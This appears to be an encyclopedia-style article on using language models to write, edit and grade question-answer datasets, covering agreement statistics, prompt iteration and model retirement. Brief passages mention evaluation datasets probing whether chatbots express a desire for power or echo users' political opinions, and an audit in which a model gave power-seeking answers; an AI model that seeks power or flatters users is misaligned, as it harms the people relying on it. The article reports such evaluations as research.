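# Language models as annotators of question-answer data, and how human raters check their work

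## What annotators of question-answer data do, and how language models took on the work

Question-answer data consists of questions paired with answers that its makers treat as correct. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers use it to test them. Producing and checking this data is usually called annotation. Until about 2023 the annotators were people, either trained assistants or crowd workers who did small paid tasks on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Language models now write, edit and grade question-answer data too, and the people still involved often see only a sample of the output. What they can learn from that sample depends on the annotator's task and on what the checkers count.

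### One item and its parts

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) built *CONDAQA*, a reading-comprehension dataset about negation, from Wikipedia passages. One passage is about the musician Gram Parsons, whose house burned down in 1973. The fire destroyed nearly everything he owned except a guitar and a Jaguar. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) gives a question about this passage, to which the answer is yes: "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?"

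The passage, the question and the "yes" make up one item. The "yes" is the reference answer, which some authors call the label or the key. Items in other datasets have no passage, or add a set of answer options.

The item is written to a specification, the instructions that define an acceptable item. In CondaQA, a question had to concern an implication of the negated statement (here, the words about the exceptions), and the answer had to be yes, no, "don't know", or a stretch of words copied from the question or the passage. An item is valid if it follows its specification and has a correct, unambiguous reference answer. "In what year did the house burn down?" has a correct answer but would be invalid in CondaQA because it has nothing to do with the negation.

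Ambiguity is harder to rule out. A pedantic reader could say that a guitar may survive a fire and still be unplayable, and so answer "don't know". To catch such cases, Ravichander and colleagues had five people answer every question in the parts of the dataset reserved for evaluation. They kept a question only if at least four of the five gave the same answer, except for some "don't know" questions that they verified themselves. This removed 1,160 items from the test set alone.

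### Writing, editing and grading

The first annotation task is writing the question and its reference answer. CondaQA's workers chose one of ten passages, wrote at least three questions about it and then answered them. Ravichander and colleagues admitted only people who passed a twelve-question exam on the instructions, paid $8 for a task that took under half an hour on average, and gave more than fifteen rounds of individual feedback. Thirty-six workers produced 14,182 question-answer pairs in about seven months. Careful crowd work takes roughly this much time and money, which explains much of the appeal of a model that writes a question in seconds.

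Editors change an existing item, either to repair a fault or to make it test something further. CondaQA's workers rewrote each passage three times: once to reword the negated statement without changing its meaning, once to change what the negation covers, and once to remove the negation. In the second kind of edit to the Parsons passage, the guitar is also destroyed and only the car survives. The question stays the same, but its answer changes to no. For 70.6% of the questions, edits of this kind changed the answer, so an editor usually has to write a new reference answer as well as new text, and can get either one wrong.

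Such edits are meant to expose models that answer from surface cues. The best model that Ravichander and colleagues tested in 2022 answered 73% of single questions correctly, but it correctly answered every question in a group of related passages only 42% of the time. People scored 91% and 81%.

In grading, the annotator judges an answer that a person or another model has given. A program can check a bare "yes" by comparing two strings, but if the reply is "He could, it was one of the few things the flames missed", the annotator has to recognise that this means yes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways to grade. The grader can score a single answer on its own, compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie, or grade with a reference solution. Comparison picks up small differences, but the number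 of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems under test. Scoring single answers requires fewer judgements, but the scores can miss those differences and may shift when the grading model changes.

### From crowd workers to models

Language models were used for a simpler task, sorting texts into categories, before they were used to annotate question-answer data. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) tested GPT-3, one of OpenAI's earlier models, on this task. The paper also compared it with ChatGPT on a sentiment task and found that ChatGPT performed about as well at lower cost.

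*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), released in March 2023, drew wide attention. It compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, with Mechanical Turk workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. Both followed the same written instructions to decide, for example, whether a text concerned content moderation and what stance it took. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, around a thirtieth of the workers' price.

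"Accuracy" in that study means agreement with research assistants whom Gilardi and colleagues had trained, measured only on texts where two of those assistants agreed. Even on these texts, ChatGPT matched the assistants only 59% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset, when judging whether a text was relevant to content moderation or politics. The researchers also reported that ChatGPT agreed with itself far more than people agreed with one another. Two runs of the model agreed on 91% or 97% of texts, depending on the randomness setting, compared with 79% for the trained assistants and 56% for the crowd workers. Two runs of one model are a weak substitute for two people, though, because a model that makes the same mistake twice still counts as agreeing with itself.

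Other groups reported similar results that year. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists one experiment in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one labelling task and matched them on two, and another in which GPT-4 beat human annotators at labelling political tweets. In all of these tasks, the model chooses from a fixed list and does not have to invent a question that has exactly one defensible answer.

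Within months, language models were also grading answers. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 open-ended two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues lead with the higher figures, but on the first part of each question these cover only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person.

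The same paper suggests that a grader can match human preferences well and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues took ten mathematics questions, showed GPT-4 two chatbots' answers in both orders, and found that it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. When it first solved each problem itself and was then given that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Ten questions are very few, but the drop is large.

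### GPT-4-class models, and what happens when they retire

Most research on language models as annotators of question-answer data used what the field loosely calls GPT-4-class models. These are GPT-4, released in March 2023, its direct successors GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and models of similar ability from other developers. Which other models qualify is a matter of judgement. In March 2024, Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, included Mistral Large and discussed Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus alongside it.

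GPT-4-class models now score well below the best models on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year after its release, longer than any model since. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and GPT-4.1 scores 138, while Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 161. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's models from August 2025, scores 141.

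Many of the models are also no longer available. OpenAI lists the retirement dates for its own models on its *Deprecations* page and in an updated list from November 2026. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates for the others.

| Model | Availability in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | Shut down 26 March 2026 |
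| GPT-4, June 2023 version; GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Shut down 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 versions; GPT-4o mini; GPT-4.1; GPT-4.1 mini | Available until 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Retired 24 September 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Retired 5 January 2026 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1; DeepSeek V3 | Open weights, no retirement date |

Although GPT-4 Turbo has been retired, raters can still examine the questions it wrote for Gill and colleagues. They can no longer have it write another hundred, or rerun the prompts to see whether a second batch is as valid as the first, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity, which it says is sometimes possible. Using the recommended replacement may not solve the problem. In *Fim de uma era*, a report in the Brazilian magazine BIT on the October shutdown, Batista (2026) points out that a substitute's answers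 may differ from the old model's.

Providers retire models quickly by the standards of academic publishing. Wolfrath and colleagues looked at 5,242 biomedical papers that named a specific model. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. In January, OpenAI will also switch off the GPT-4o version they used to extract the model names. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a provider withdrew four of the study's eight model variants just a month after the measurements.

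Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, note that human annotators leave projects too, but a researcher can train new ones on the same guidelines. Nobody can guarantee that a successor model will behave like the old one. They recommend choosing a backup from among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. They tested this approach on nine text-classification tasks from management research. Wherever a closed model performed best, they found at least one open-weight model whose performance was not statistically distinguishable from it. This is encouraging, but samples of the size they recommend, typically 100 to 200 documents, can be too small to detect a moderate gap, and none of the nine tasks involved writing questions.

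Newer models already do the same jobs. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) used it with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the labels of grammar-test items. Newer models are more capable, but it is still unsettled whether such models can replace people. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran a statistical replacement test on 18 models and 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompt.

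### Agreement, correctness and usefulness

A check on a model annotator can measure whether the model agrees with people, whether its answers are correct, or whether the finished dataset serves its intended purpose. Published evaluations often report only agreement and leave the reader to infer the other two.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish reference agreement from true agreement. Let *y* be an item's true label, *r* its human reference label, and *ŷ* the model's label. Reference agreement is the probability that *ŷ* = *r*, and true agreement is the probability that *ŷ* = *y*. Researchers usually want to know true agreement but can observe only reference agreement.

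A model's score against human labels can be much lower or higher than its accuracy. Suppose the labels are "valid" and "invalid", the human reference is right on 90% of items, the model is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. The two match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, so the model scores 86%. If the model instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the people, it scores 100% but is right on 90% of items.

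A person can check some answers directly, for example by recalculating them from the formula in medical-calculation sets such as MedCalc-Bench. For many other items, such as which of two replies is more helpful, human judgement is the only standard. Researchers then rely on agreement among annotators because, as Omar and colleagues explain, if people who work independently agree more often than they would by chance, their labels carry some shared signal. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement, and in 34% of those cases the raters were willing to switch. Agreement measured after that step would have been weaker evidence about GPT-4, because the raters' labels would no longer have been independent of its judgement.

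Usefulness has to be judged across the whole dataset. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of CondaQA and of DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset about quantities. Much of the output was valid, and researchers who compared edited passages generally thought the model's edits followed the guidelines better than the human ones. But the model's versions were easier for other language models and ranked those models differently than the human-written versions did. This makes them less useful for showing where models fail, and checking the validity of each item separately would not reveal the problem.

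### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Gilardi and colleagues used this measure, called percentage agreement, when they compared people with ChatGPT. But when one label is much more common than the other, two raters can agree often even if they hardly look at the items.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

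κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less than that. The chance term comes from how often each rater uses each label. (Kappa is for two raters; Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of them.)

Suppose two raters look at 100 model-written items. Each calls 90 of them valid, and they give the same verdict on 84. Those totals fix all the other counts:

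| | Rater B: valid | Rater B: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: valid | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A: invalid | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 84% of the items, but they would agree nearly as often by chance. If each had assigned 90 "valid" and 10 "invalid" verdicts at random, both would say "valid" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would say "invalid" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The table shows that each rater judged ten items invalid, but they had only two of these in common.

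Comparing kappas between datasets with very different shares of bad items is also risky. If the same two raters had each called 50 items valid and still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa can also change sharply when counts are small. In the original example, if the raters had agreed on one more bad item while each kept the same totals, agreement would rise to 86% and kappa would double to 0.22.

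People who check annotation usually work with lopsided data, since most items in a usable dataset are fine. Tang and Qu had 348 pairs of English sentences, each with a label saying which sentence is the acceptable one. About twenty people had judged each pair, and for 19 pairs the label did not have majority support. When the three models had to choose a sentence from each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. Yet they caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while a single person caught 47%. A program that approved every label would also have agreed with the majority on about 95% of pairs, without catching any of the unsupported labels.

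## How a model writes and edits questions and answers

Researchers who have a model write their questions usually turn the annotation guidelines into a prompt, have the model produce several candidates for each passage, and use further model calls to filter out the bad ones. One of the researchers reads a small sample of what is left and revises the prompt, repeating this until the results look good enough or stop improving. The same person then reads a larger sample, and the researchers publish the share of valid items in it as the measure of the data's quality.

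### Generating and filtering in 2022

Researchers at Anthropic automated most of the generating and filtering in 2022, before GPT-4 came out. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) presents the 154 datasets they produced, which test how language models behave, for example whether a chatbot expresses a desire for power or repeats a user's political opinions back to them.

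Researchers chose the answer first and then had a model write a question to fit it. To test for openness to experience, they asked the model for statements that an open person would agree with and others would not, then swapped "agree" and "disagree" in the request to get statements for the opposite answer. They turned each statement, such as "I dislike reading fictional stories", into a yes/no question about whether the chatbot would say it. Nobody had to work out the reference answer, because it followed from the request that produced the statement.

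Some statements still did not fit their intended answer. The model therefore wrote 5,000 statements for each answer, and a second model estimated how likely each one was to fit. Perez and colleagues kept up to 500 with the highest estimates. Three crowd workers then judged each item in a sample of at least 100 per dataset. Across 133 datasets of this kind, the majority of workers agreed with the reference answer for 95.5% of items and found it unambiguous for 94.5%.

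The same team had the model write multiple-choice questions on sixteen topics related to risks from advanced AI, with a few hand-written examples in each prompt, and had crowd workers write questions on the same topics. The reference answer was correct for 93% of the model's questions and 97% of the workers'. Perez and colleagues conclude that the model's datasets approach the quality of human ones. That is a fair reading of the percentages, but the model's reference answers were wrong more than twice as often as the workers'.

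Answers to questions about behaviour are easier to get right than most. A question about openness only needs an answer that an open person would give, while the answer to a reading-comprehension question has to follow from the passage. Perez and colleagues expect their method to suit questions about behaviour better than questions about knowledge, since a model cannot reliably write questions on topics outside its knowledge. Their model did badly on cryptography, for example.

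The filter also favoured obvious items, because it kept the ones that the second model rated most confidently. One crowd worker had expected more statements in the middle of the psychopathy scale, but found blunt declarations of caring about others or having no remorse. When the researchers asked for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, they got "I support slavery", which nearly everybody rejects.

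A 2024 audit of the sixteen multiple-choice sets found faults that the crowd workers' averages do not show. Some answer options ended in notes such as "(CORRECT)", and others contained hallucinated formatting tags around meaningless strings. Some records had answer options but no question, and others had several questions. The layout varied from item to item, whereas the human-written questions all followed one pattern. Some questions appeared more than ten times. A worker who sees one item at a time cannot notice the repetition and would reasonably approve every copy.

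In the sets on power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the entire answer key was inverted. The mistake probably entered the files after the crowd workers' check, because two inverted keys out of sixteen would have kept the workers' average agreement with the key below about 88%, and it was 93%. The audit also found that the model Claude 3 Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The inverted key could explain part of that gap, since inversion would turn 12% into 88%. But the average gap across the sixteen topics was also large, at 23 percentage points.

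### From guidelines to a working prompt

Perez and colleagues used one general prompt for all 133 yes/no datasets. Gill and colleagues needed many more attempts when they had GPT-4 Turbo rebuild parts of CondaQA and DROP, whose questions must meet several conditions at once.

A CondaQA question must be about an implication of the negation. A DROP question must require what its makers call discrete reasoning, such as counting, sorting or subtracting figures from the passage, and its answer can't be copied directly from the text. One of the three authors read sixteen questions from each promising version of the prompt and judged whether they met these guidelines. People, not GPT-4 Turbo, later supplied the reference answers, so these validity figures apply only to the questions.

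| Version | CondaQA prompt | Valid | DROP prompt | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crowd workers' full instructions | 18.7% | Crowd workers' instructions | 62.5% |
| 2 | Crowd workers' instructions for questions only | 25.0% | New prompt | 25.0% |
| 3 | New prompt | 37.5% | Filter out simple questions | 31.3% |
| 4 | Filter by topic, implication and answer type | 68.7% | Filter out compound questions and wrong answer types | 43.8% |
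| 5 | Filter out questions that restate the negation | 81.2% | Add a list of reasoning types | 75.0% |
| 6 | Add a list of reasoning types | 37.5% | Filter out questions that need outside knowledge | 100% |
| Larger sample | Version 5, 114 questions | 72.8% | Version 6, 115 questions | 88.7% |

The new CondaQA prompt broke the task into steps. GPT-4 Turbo had to find what the negation applied to, undo the negation, consider what followed from that change, and then write a question whose answer would change if the negation were absent. Even so, only 6 of 16 questions were valid. Most of the improvement came from filtering. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, separate model calls checked them against the conditions, and the first question to pass every check was kept.

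A little algebra shows how much such a filter can do. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *s* the probability that the filter passes a valid one, and *f* the probability that it passes an invalid one. The share of valid questions among those that pass is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. Writing eight questions instead of two makes it more likely that at least one passes, but does not make a question that passes more likely to be valid. If *p* is 0.375, as it was before filtering, a final validity of 72.8% means that the filter passed valid questions at about 4.5 times the rate of invalid ones. This is a rough estimate, since the 0.375 comes from sixteen questions.

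Advice about prompts did not transfer well between the two datasets. A list of reasoning types, with examples, raised validity on DROP from 7 to 12 of 16, but a similar list lowered it on CondaQA from 13 to 6. Gill and colleagues also conclude that guidelines written for people make poor prompts. The CondaQA questions support this, but the DROP figures are less clear. On DROP, the crowd workers' instructions produced 10 valid questions out of 16, and the rewritten prompt did not beat that until its third revision.

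### Editing passages and questions

Some edits took more prompting than others. When Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the crowd workers' instructions for rewording a negation, 15 of its 16 edits were valid. They needed ten versions of the prompt for edits that change what a negation covers, and none of the 16 edits made with the first version was valid.

One step forward was to have the model check its own edit by means of a question. In the passage about Gram Parsons, the fire destroyed nearly everything "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". The prompt has four steps, shown here with invented outputs:

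1. Identify what the phrase "with the exception of" negates. (The destruction of the guitar and the automobile.)
2. Write a question to which the negated thing is the answer. ("What survived the fire?" "A guitar and an automobile.")
3. Edit the sentence so that this answer changes, but keep the phrase. ("With the exception of an automobile.")
4. Put the new sentence back into the passage and fix anything that no longer makes sense, such as a later remark about Parsons playing the guitar.

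This raised the number of valid edits from 10 to 12 of 16. In the last version, the researchers also had the model write several edits and filter out passages that were incoherent or where the answer had not really changed. With this version, 14 of 16 edits were valid.

In DROP, a compositional edit adds a reasoning step to a question, and a temporal edit changes the order or dates of events in the passage.

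| Type of edit | First prompt, 16 edits | Final prompt, 16 edits | Final prompt, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA: reword the negation | 75.0% | 100% | 96.5% of 114 |
| CondaQA: remove the negation | 62.5% | 100% | 98.2% of 114 |
| CondaQA: change what the negation covers | 0% | 87.5% | 88.6% of 114 |
| DROP: add a reasoning step | 12.5% | 81.2% | 65.0% of 100 |
| DROP: change the order of events | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.0% of 100 |

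Adding a reasoning step was the hardest task for GPT-4 Turbo. One original question asked how many field goals the kicker Cairo Santos made in a football game. The model added "if the total number of field goals in the game was 5". This made the question longer, but answering it still only requires counting Santos's field goals.

Errors also accumulate when items are used as a set. A CondaQA bundle consists of a question, the original passage and three edited passages, and it is usable only if the question and all three edits are valid. If the errors were independent, about 61% of bundles would be fully valid (0.728 × 0.965 × 0.982 × 0.886), even though at least 88.6% of the edits of each type were valid.

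### From a small sample to a large one

All 16 DROP questions in the smaller sample were valid, compared with 88.7% in the larger one. Gill and colleagues give the larger sample's size as 100 in the text and 115 in the appendix. It must have been 115, because 102 out of 115 is 88.7%, while a sample of 100 would give a whole-number percentage.

A drop like this could easily happen by chance. If 88.7% of all the questions were valid, the chance that sixteen random ones would all be valid is 0.887¹⁶, or about 15%. At the 95% confidence level, sixteen valid questions out of sixteen is compatible with a true rate as low as 79%.

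Luck alone would produce rises as well as falls, but six of the seven final prompts for questions and edits scored lower on the larger sample. Only the prompt for changing what a negation covers scored higher, by about one point. Such drops are to be expected when researchers revise a prompt until it does well on a handful of examples and then report the best version. The small sample is useful for finding problems with a prompt, but its score is a poor estimate of the dataset's quality. Only the larger sample can give a good estimate, because it wasn't used to choose the prompt.

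The author who judged validity reviewed 421 questions and 926 edits across all the versions and final samples. GPT-4 Turbo saved the work of writing them, but someone still had to check each one against guidelines that take time to learn.

### A comparison with human-written items

Everything so far had depended on one person's judgement, so Gill and colleagues recruited 16 researchers and doctoral students in natural language processing, paid them $16 an hour, and asked them to imagine they were designing a test of reasoning. The raters saw 63 pairs of questions and 125 pairs of edits. In each pair, one item came from GPT-4 Turbo and the other from the original dataset, in random order. The raters chose the item that better met the specification or declared a tie, and they could mark either item as invalid.

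| Type of item | Model's items valid: author | Model's items valid: raters | Human items valid: raters | Raters prefer model's | Raters prefer human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 77% | 65% | 58% | 35% | 32% |
| CondaQA: reword the negation | 90% | 77% | 65% | 32% | 19% |
| CondaQA: remove the negation | 94% | 84% | 90% | 29% | 19% |
| CondaQA: change what the negation covers | 87% | 65% | 61% | 39% | 35% |
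| DROP questions | 84% | 81% | 78% | 25% | 19% |
| DROP: add a reasoning step | 53% | 78% | 84% | 19% | 34% |

(The published preference for the model's edits that remove a negation is 20.0%, but that row then adds up to only 91%. With 29%, or 9 of 31 pairs, it adds up to 100%.)

Gill and colleagues say that the raters often preferred the model's items, but the lead is small. Over all six rows, each covering only 31 or 32 pairs, the raters preferred the model's item 56 times and the human one 50 times, with 82 ties. The differences in validity are just as small, at one to four items per row. When the researchers looked only at model items that both the rater and the author had accepted, the model led in every row, for example by 58% to 21% on changing what a negation covers. But this compares the model's best items with human items that nobody screened in the same way.

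More surprisingly, the raters accepted only 58% of the original CondaQA questions, which came from seven months of careful crowd work. Gill and colleagues still consider these questions valid. They think the crowd workers interpreted the definitions slightly differently and added their own touches, and that these small departures stood out next to simple items that followed the definitions exactly.

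The raters and the author also often disagreed about which questions were valid. The published percentages imply that, of the model's 31 CondaQA questions, both accepted 15 and both rejected 2. They therefore agreed on 17 questions, or 55%, which is less than the 58% expected by chance and gives a Cohen's kappa of −0.07. The same calculation gives 0.45 for DROP questions. The samples are small, but the CondaQA result means that a different reader could have chosen a rather different set of valid questions, and therefore a different best prompt.

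Some disagreements depend on how charitably one reads the question. One DROP question asks how many yards Josh Brown's fourth-quarter field goals were. He made two, of 23 and 46 yards. The author accepted the question because a reader can add the two distances, but the rater may have objected that it does not ask for a total.

In other cases the author caught a fault that the rater probably missed. One edited question asks for the sum of the percentage of Ukrainians who are not Christians and the percentage who are non-believers or atheists. These groups overlap by an unknown amount, so the author judged that the question has no certain answer. The edit does add a reasoning step, as the definition requires, and Gill and colleagues suspect that the raters checked only for that. This may be why the raters accepted 78% of such edits and the author only 53%. A rater who had tried to answer the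 question would have been more likely to notice the fault.

A model might also do well in such a comparison by reproducing human questions from its training data. To test this, the researchers compared 50 generated questions for each dataset with the human questions about the same passages. Nine of the DROP questions paraphrased a human one, while none of the CondaQA questions did. DROP has up to 70 human questions for a single passage, so some overlap is likely even without memorisation.

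### Whether the model's version is as hard

A dataset meant to expose the weaknesses of language models has to be difficult for them. To compare the difficulty of the two versions, Gill and colleagues first needed reference answers for the generated questions. They recruited 59 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, collected three answers for each combination of question and passage, and kept those where two of the three agreed. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744. This left 44 complete CondaQA bundles and 50 DROP questions paired with their edits.

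Two matching answers out of three is a lenient standard. If all three people choose between yes and no, at least two always agree. If they picked at random from yes, no and "don't know", at least two would still agree 78% of the time. The original CondaQA required four out of five, so the generated version may well contain more ambiguous questions.

The researchers then ran seven models from six families on both versions, five times each. On CondaQA, they counted a bundle as correct only if the model answered the question correctly for all four passages. On DROP, they used token F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

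| Model | CondaQA bundles, human-written | CondaQA bundles, model-written | DROP F1, human-written | DROP F1, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.5 | 44.5 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 50.9 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 40.5 | 47.3 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 39.5 | 71.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0 | 40.9 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
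| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.9 | 44.5 | 57.1 | 77.9 |

Most scores are higher on the generated version, but on CondaQA, Gemini and Llama did significantly worse on the generated bundles. They had particular trouble with generated passages that remove the negation, and Gill and colleagues found no pattern in the logs to explain this. On single CondaQA questions, without the edited passages, six of the seven models scored higher on the generated version and Llama scored the same on both.

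The rankings matter more to anyone who uses such a test to choose between models. Gemini comes first and GPT-4o last on the human-written bundles, and the two swap places on the generated ones. But with only 44 bundles, each score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and running a model five times on the same bundles does little to reduce it. The order of the models in the middle is mostly noise. On DROP, the only change in the main-score ranking is that Claude and Gemini swap places.

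The human questions behind the DROP gap of 17 to 22 points were unusually hard, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks that generated questions are easier. The researchers had to use human questions that already had compositional edits so that they could compare edits as well. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on these questions, but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test set, which the researchers ran to check their code. That is almost the same as its 83.9 on the generated questions. GPT-4 Turbo's questions are therefore much easier than this selection of human questions, but for GPT-4o at least they are about as hard as DROP in general. The CondaQA comparison does not have this problem, because scores on the small sample were similar to those on the full development set.

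The human CondaQA questions are longer, averaging 27 words to the generated questions' 18. For a passage stating that adult manatees lack premolars, a crowd worker asked whether an unknown skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee, and GPT-4 Turbo asked nearly the same question about a canine tooth that someone discovered. Many other human questions require more steps of reasoning, like one that asks whether a composer's estate would be earning noticeable royalties today from a song that, according to the passage, "is rarely heard".

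### Whether better prompts would help

Gill and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed better ways to prompt the model and that another model might write more valid items. They doubt that either would solve the problem, since a valid item can still be easy. To optimise for difficulty, a researcher would have to generate a set, check its validity, pay at least three people to answer each question, run several models on it, and then repeat the process with a new prompt. That would use up much of the saving. It would also mean selecting questions because models fail on them, which critics say can make a dataset unnatural.

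The prompts may have helped make the questions easier for models. They divided the writing into small steps and checked each one, which made the questions more valid but may also have produced questions that a model can solve in the same small steps. Gill and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. A fairly simple test would be to measure the difficulty of the valid questions from each version of the prompt and see whether it falls as validity rises.

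They studied only two datasets, though with seven writing and editing tasks, and did not measure how diverse the questions were or how well they covered the subject. For now they recommend generated questions for large, cheap sets of simple checks and human writers for complex reasoning. That seems reasonable given the CondaQA results, but the DROP results support it less strongly.

### Newer models as question writers

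Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo make few outright mistakes in ordinary exam questions. In *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026), experts rated 100 multiple-choice items by GPT-5 and 100 by ReQUESTA, a system that divides the writing among several model-based agents. Every reference answer was correct, and the wrong options (distractors) were in fact wrong in nearly all cases. The experts rated the quality of the distractors lower, though ReQUESTA's were better than those GPT-5 wrote alone. Weak distractors make an item easier than it looks, because a test-taker can rule them out without knowing the answer.

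For *VeriMath* (2026), mathematics teachers reviewed 83 exam questions written by two small open-weight models, without knowing which model had written each one. A question passed if it was correct, matched the curriculum, and scored at least 4 out of 5 for both level and clarity. Here too, most questions were correct and on topic, but far fewer passed, because many were at the wrong level or did not read like exam questions.

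Model-written questions can also be harder than expected. According to *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), earlier comparisons with student results suggest that students sometimes score lower on model-written questions than on human-written ones, even when experts have reviewed the questions favourably. Experts can tell from reading a question whether it is clear and correct, but they have to guess how many students will get it right.

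Experts may also approve a question and then disagree about its answer. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, eight chemists reviewed 600 questions that had already passed a model's screening. All 600 met the quality threshold in the chemists' ratings. But when the chemists answered the questions without seeing the reference answers, fewer than five of the eight chose the reference answer on about 36 questions (6%).

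Some projects now also use models to check the questions. In the quality audit for *SPM-Bench* (2026), an automatically generated test about scanning probe microscopy, four models from different companies scored a sample of 200 questions. GPT-5.5 gave an average of 3.86 out of 5 and Qwen 3.6 Max gave 4.71, so the result depends heavily on which model does the grading. The paper treats the scores as strong evidence of near-expert quality, but the audit includes no human scores that could show which model is more accurate.

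## How a model grades answers, and how its errors are corrected in the totals

A grader with a reference answer only has to decide whether another answer means the same thing. Models grade short answers well, but they do less well when answers are a paragraph long or must be judged against a list of criteria. Their mistakes tend to be mostly too lenient or mostly too strict, so a larger test does not average them out. If people have checked a sample of the verdicts, a researcher can estimate this bias and adjust the overall score, although the adjustment does not show which individual verdicts were wrong.

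### Grading against a reference answer

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a widely used OpenAI test of short factual questions that models must answer from memory. The grader, GPT-4.1, receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, which it grades as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The prompt illustrates the grades with examples, one of which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and gives Malia and Sasha as the reference answer.

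| Candidate answer, in short | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sasha and Malia, in lower case | Correct | Order and capitals do not matter |
| Probably Malia and Sasha, but I would have to check | Correct | It hedges but commits to the right answer |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | The third name contradicts the reference |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Not attempted | It lists guesses without choosing one |
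| I don't know | Not attempted | It contradicts nothing |

The third grade greatly affects some scores. The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of the percentage correct among all questions and the percentage correct among attempted questions. Haas and colleagues call this an F1-score, but it differs from the F1 used for graders further down. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. It was right on 19.2% of all questions and 54.1% of those it attempted, which gives a score of 28.3. If the grader had marked every refusal as incorrect, both percentages and the score would have been 19.2.

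To find out where the original OpenAI prompt was unreliable, Haas and colleagues collected answers from several models and had the grader judge each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0, a setting that makes its output very random. They then read the answers on which the ten grades differed most. Four kinds of answer kept causing trouble:

- The answer is right but adds information or corrects an assumption in the question.
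- A number is close but not exact, such as 180 stars an hour when the reference says 200.
- The answer says that the information does not exist or is hard to find.
- The answer hedges or pushes back without quite refusing.

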